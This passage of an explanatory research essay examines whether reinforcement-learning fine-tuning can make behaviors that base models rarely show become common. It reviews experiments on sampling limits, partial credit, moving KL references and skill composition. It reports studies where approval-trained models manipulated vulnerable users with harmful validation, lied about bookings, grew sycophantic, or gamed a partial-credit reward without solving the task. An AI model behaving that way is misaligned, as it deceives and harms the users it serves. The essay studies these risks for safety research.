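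They reply that the simulation does not have to represent typical users. The therapy result requires only a small minority who reward harmful validation, which they think is plausible. People may like answers that support their views, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to notice what a chatbot has done out of sight. The team did not run the experiment with real users because repeated deployment would be expensive and could harm the participants.

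The reply argues persuasively that such training could produce manipulation, but it doesn't estimate how often it would. The simulated minority also gave consistent ratings, while real users who like bad advice might rate it erratically or rarely rate it at all, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

The GPT-4o update, released several months after the paper, is the best available evidence from real users because it added a reward based on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI also saw stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its statements describes a model that singled out vulnerable users, so the update supports the experiments' general result more than their result about targeting.

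Paid raters should be harder to target than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general, such as confident prose or invented evidence. But Williams and colleagues note that some developers have raters hold their own conversations with the model, and what those raters write can reveal who they are and what they want to hear.

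## When training produces behavior the starting model almost never showed

The KL formulas give the smallest divergence at which a rare behavior could become common, but they don't show whether training would find that behavior. Training can reward only the answers it samples. The larger final summarization model diverged from its reference by 14 nats, enough in principle to raise a behavior's frequency from one summary in 6 trillion to one in two. But a sample of a million summaries would almost certainly include no example to reward. For very rare behaviors, sampling therefore limits a single round of selection much more tightly than a typical KL budget does.

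### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this limit most precisely in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In each game, obstacles such as a locked chest block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For the chest, the familiar tool is a key, which opens an unchanged lock on 80% of tries. Some locks have changed, and only the other tool, a hammer, works on those. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that a given lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The best player therefore tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

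The team wrote the games, so it could vary how often the models saw a player switch after two failures, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. It then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. Each run had 102,400 attempts and no KL penalty.

Models learned to switch to the hammer in 21 of 30 runs when they had done so in one in 23 decisions before training, but in none of 90 runs when they had done so in one in 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, training lowered the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward.

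GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so a group trains the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The team could calculate the expected number of successful groups before training by adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run. Across 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

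The number of attempts was a worse predictor. With attempts in groups of four, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, but with the same number of attempts in 400 groups of 256, only 1 of 10 did. If 5% of locks have changed, only about 20 of those 400 groups could contain a winning switch. When each of the same 400 problems was shown eight times, all 10 runs learned to switch.

The team then went back to the one-in-232 level and gave 20 runs four or eight times the original budget. This time 15 of them learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted based on the count. For a switch ten times rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it.

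The games tested nine pairings of an obstacle with its familiar tool, and most runs learned to switch tools on all nine (53 of 210) or on none (138). In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced the general skill of trying the other tool after the familiar one fails, and that skill carried over to this obstacle. A low base rate on one kind of prompt therefore does little to stop training from producing a behavior there if related prompts supply enough successes.

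In a separate test, a strong KL penalty (β = 1) raised the number of successful groups that a run needed by only about half, but a run counted as successful once the probability of switching had risen by more than five percentage points on most of the obstacles. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty can raise the odds of any answer at most 2.7-fold. The test therefore shows that learning can start under a strong penalty, but not that it would go far.

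The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, but it gives a rough sense of scale. If a run of a million answers also needed about 35 successes, a behavior with a base rate of one in 29,000 would have roughly even odds of being learned. Raising that behavior to half of all answers takes at least 4.4 nats, so with any larger KL budget, sampling would be a tighter limit than the budget.

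### Whether training only finds the same answers sooner

The best-known evidence for the second premise is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They found that models trained with verifiable rewards solve more problems than their base models when each gets a few attempts, but that the base models catch up when each gets many. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. The comparisons in *The Invisible Leash* also support this conclusion.

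In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern with the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. The table gives the share of 120 AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with some of the trained model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
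| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The last column shows how few token choices differed between the two models. At about 4% of positions, the models ranked different next tokens first, and the text used the trained model's token. The base model generated the rest. This recovered about 90% of the single-attempt gain. It also nearly doubled the length of the answers, because each substituted token changed what the base model generated next. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was alone enough to recover 35% of the gain.

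The choices had to suit their context. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, its accuracy fell by more than half. They also caution that the hybrid's lead at 256 attempts doesn't prove that training created reasoning the base model could not have produced.

A tuned model can thus write mostly as its reference would and still reach different conclusions. An assistant trained on approval could depart from its reference at only a few points, such as whether to open with agreement or mention a side effect, and otherwise write ordinary human prose. The experiment covered only mathematics, so it is not evidence that this happens. Researchers could use the same method to check, by swapping tokens between a sycophantic model and its reference to see how few swaps transfer the sycophancy.

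A standard KL penalty resists such changes. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a small model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to choose differently than it usually did. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its starting value. Accuracy was much higher when they reduced the penalty wherever the starting model had low confidence. The same change could weaken protection against flattery, though, because a model may have equally low confidence about whether to contradict a user.

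Some of the debate over Yue, Chen and colleagues' result confuses sharpening with selection by reward. Sharpening makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, without any outside judgment of them. Selection by reward can instead favor an answer to which the model gave low probability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two on mathematics. Sharpening gave limited gains and often made training unstable, while training on correctness gave steady gains, especially on hard problems. This counts against the idea that training only sharpens, but it is compatible with the second premise, which allows any reweighting that a reward can produce.

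### Credit for getting partway

Rewarding partial success can lead a model toward an answer that it rarely gives in full. Suppose an answer requires three steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1% once it has taken the one before, so it gives the whole answer once in a million attempts on average. If only the whole answer earns reward, the model needs about 35 million attempts to produce it 35 times. If each step earns reward, and the model masters one before moving on to the next, it needs about 10,500 attempts to succeed 35 times at every step.

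*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to produce an exact line from a film. One reward gave credit only for the complete line. The other also gave credit for near misses, based on how many single-character edits would turn the model's text into the line.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the complete line only | Reward for near misses too |
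|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

They did the same with one AIME problem, which a 7-billion-parameter model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer alone raised the solve rate to 10.2%. When a second model also gave credit for five intermediate steps, with more for the later ones, the rate reached 92.2%.

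The figures from Clay and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviors with almost no chance of appearing under the base model. A line that appears once in 200 answers is rare, but it would probably show up in a few hundred samples. Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training, and it still never did after training with partial credit.

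Partial credit can also teach a model something other than the target behavior. The team had trained one copy of the model to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem. With partial credit, that copy's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. The scheme gave exactly 0.6 for completing all five steps without the right answer, and also for one near miss, so the copy may have learned to get that reward instead of solving the problem.

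Human ratings give partial credit automatically, whereas developers of reasoning models have to design it. A user who would rate outright flattery 9 out of 10 may rate mild encouragement 7 and a blunt correction 5. Each small move toward flattery then gets a slightly higher rating, so training can reinforce the shift before the model ever produces the extreme version. Williams and colleagues' repeated rounds of training on simulated users' ratings probably worked this way.

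### Combining skills the model already has

Training can also combine familiar steps into a procedure that the starting model almost never completes. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only a correct final string.

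The trained model improved on problems that combined more functions than any it had practiced, using functions it had not combined during this training. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no improvement on these longer problems, so the reward had to depend on combining functions.

Rejection fine-tuning, which is closer to pure selection, did much worse. It trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. When trained on the same two-function problems, the model never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers an explanation from a similar experiment. A correct answer can contain invalid steps that didn't prevent a correct result, and imitation copies them along with the valid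 ones. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, and it makes a step less likely if the step is more common in failures than in successes.

Their own experiment comes closest to showing behavior from outside a model's effective support. They trained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning on easier problems, the model solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

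The model produced new shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Its original training text had contained only single replacements, and Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single replacements by about step 12,500. They appeared reliably only if the original text had contained several reductions in a row, rather than the same number scattered among other moves.

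The result also held for Qwen3-4B, which had first learned to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts on four sets of 40 that were too long for that method. It also used one kind of shortcut that no training problem had required. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of these circuits, even in 1,024 attempts.

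Other experiments found limits:

- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations, but only if earlier training had included some chained examples. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model knew each calculation separately.
- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models directly on problems with four string functions, and accuracy stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on worked examples of combined functions, accuracy was 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.
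- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success on some unseen combinations of programming skills rose from near zero to 60–70%, while problems that called for a qualitatively new kind of solution stayed near zero.

*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The sampling limit may explain much of the difference, because a model that starts with four-function problems almost never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce, while a model that starts with two-function problems sometimes does.

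Taken literally, the second premise implies that none of this behavior is new. But a developer who sampled the starting model on the hardest problems would have concluded that it could not solve them, and that conclusion would have been useless for predicting what the model could do after training on easier problems. Similarly, an assistant that can flatter users and recall their worries has the abilities needed for targeted manipulation, even if it almost never combines them.

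### Moving the reference

The first premise, that the tuned model stays close to the pretrained one, gradually fails if developers repeatedly replace the reference model with a more recent version of the tuned model, as ProRL does. In the ideal case, each complete round multiplies every answer's weight by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k.

In the antibiotics example, a second round raises the probability of the manipulative answer from 12.6% to 63.5%, and four rounds raise it to 99.4%. The coefficient β in the code stays at 1 throughout.

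Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, compared fixed and moving constraints on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the moving constraint, they had the original model correct each of the policy's answers with as few changes as possible, then trained the policy toward the corrected version. They tested this constraint on programming problems and on general conversation prompts, where a public reward model scored the answers.

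With a fixed KL penalty, the divergence and the reward both leveled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the divergence rose sharply. With the moving constraint, both kept rising. This is good evidence that a fixed penalty holds a policy back, and that developers who want higher scores have a reason to replace it.

In the conversation test, Ma and colleagues measured success with the same learned reward model that they trained against, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. Their method also discards any correction that scores lower than the original answer. If the original answer contained flattery and removing it lowered the score, the constraint would not apply.

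### Training without a penalty

Lambert lists reasoning models trained without a KL penalty, and Mittal and colleagues describe pure reward maximization as common on tasks with checkable answers. But some large reasoning recipes, including DeepSeek-R1's, have kept the penalty. The first premise therefore has more support in preference tuning than in the later training that turns the assistant into a problem-solver or an agent.

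A model trained without the KL penalty can still stay close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on language models and robots. When both methods did equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. They attribute this to training on the model's own samples, which favors solutions close to the starting model, whereas supervised training can end up arbitrarily far away. In Lambert's summary, forgetting grew in proportion to the divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to fresh samples from the model rather than to choices such as a KL term.

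This supports the first premise even for recipes without a penalty. But the closest successful policy can still be far from the starting model if success requires a large change, and it can be the wrong policy. Suppose an evaluator gives full marks to two kinds of answer. One agrees with the user's mistake and has a base rate of 30%, and the other explains the truth so well that the user accepts it, with a base rate of one in 10,000. The closest policy that always earns full marks keeps the ratio between them at 3,000 to one, so it agrees with the mistake 99.97% of the time, at a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats. A bias toward small changes therefore favors whichever kind of full-mark answer was already more common.

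### From puzzles to approval

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and code. Of the experiments compared here, only Williams and colleagues' training on simulated users produced evaluator steering, and that experiment mixed several routes.

| Route to a rare behavior | Evidence from reasoning or puzzles | Evidence from evaluator steering |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | None in these experiments |
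| Partial credit | Clay and colleagues | Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users gave graded ratings |
| Repeated rounds or a moving reference | ProRL; Ma and colleagues | Williams and colleagues for repeated rounds; unclear whether the reference moved |
| Combining skills | Yuan and colleagues; Abdulsalam and colleagues | None in these experiments |
| A few changed decisions | Zhang and colleagues | None in these experiments |
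| Spread to cases that training never rewarded | Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Williams and colleagues, whose model lied about bookings after training only on harmful advice |

The starting model's rates of the worst replies are unknown, so even the entries in the last column don't establish that training produced behavior outside that model's effective support.

In preference tuning, developers usually keep the penalty and train for less time than in these puzzles, which makes it less likely that a rare behavior will gradually become common. But a puzzle gives no reward until an attempt succeeds, whereas an evaluator's scores nearly always differ a little between answers, so almost every group of answers provides a training signal. Ordinary selection can increase agreement with mistaken users without any of these routes, because common models already show it often enough. The routes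 matter more for manipulation of a particular person, which may start out very rare.

Developers could estimate that risk before training the way Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did. Developers would sample the reference model on the training prompts, find how often an answer is manipulative and outscores the others in its group, and multiply that rate by the number of groups planned. An expected count of several hundred would be a clear warning, but a count near zero would be weaker evidence of safety, because milder answers that score well can make manipulative ones more common as training goes on.
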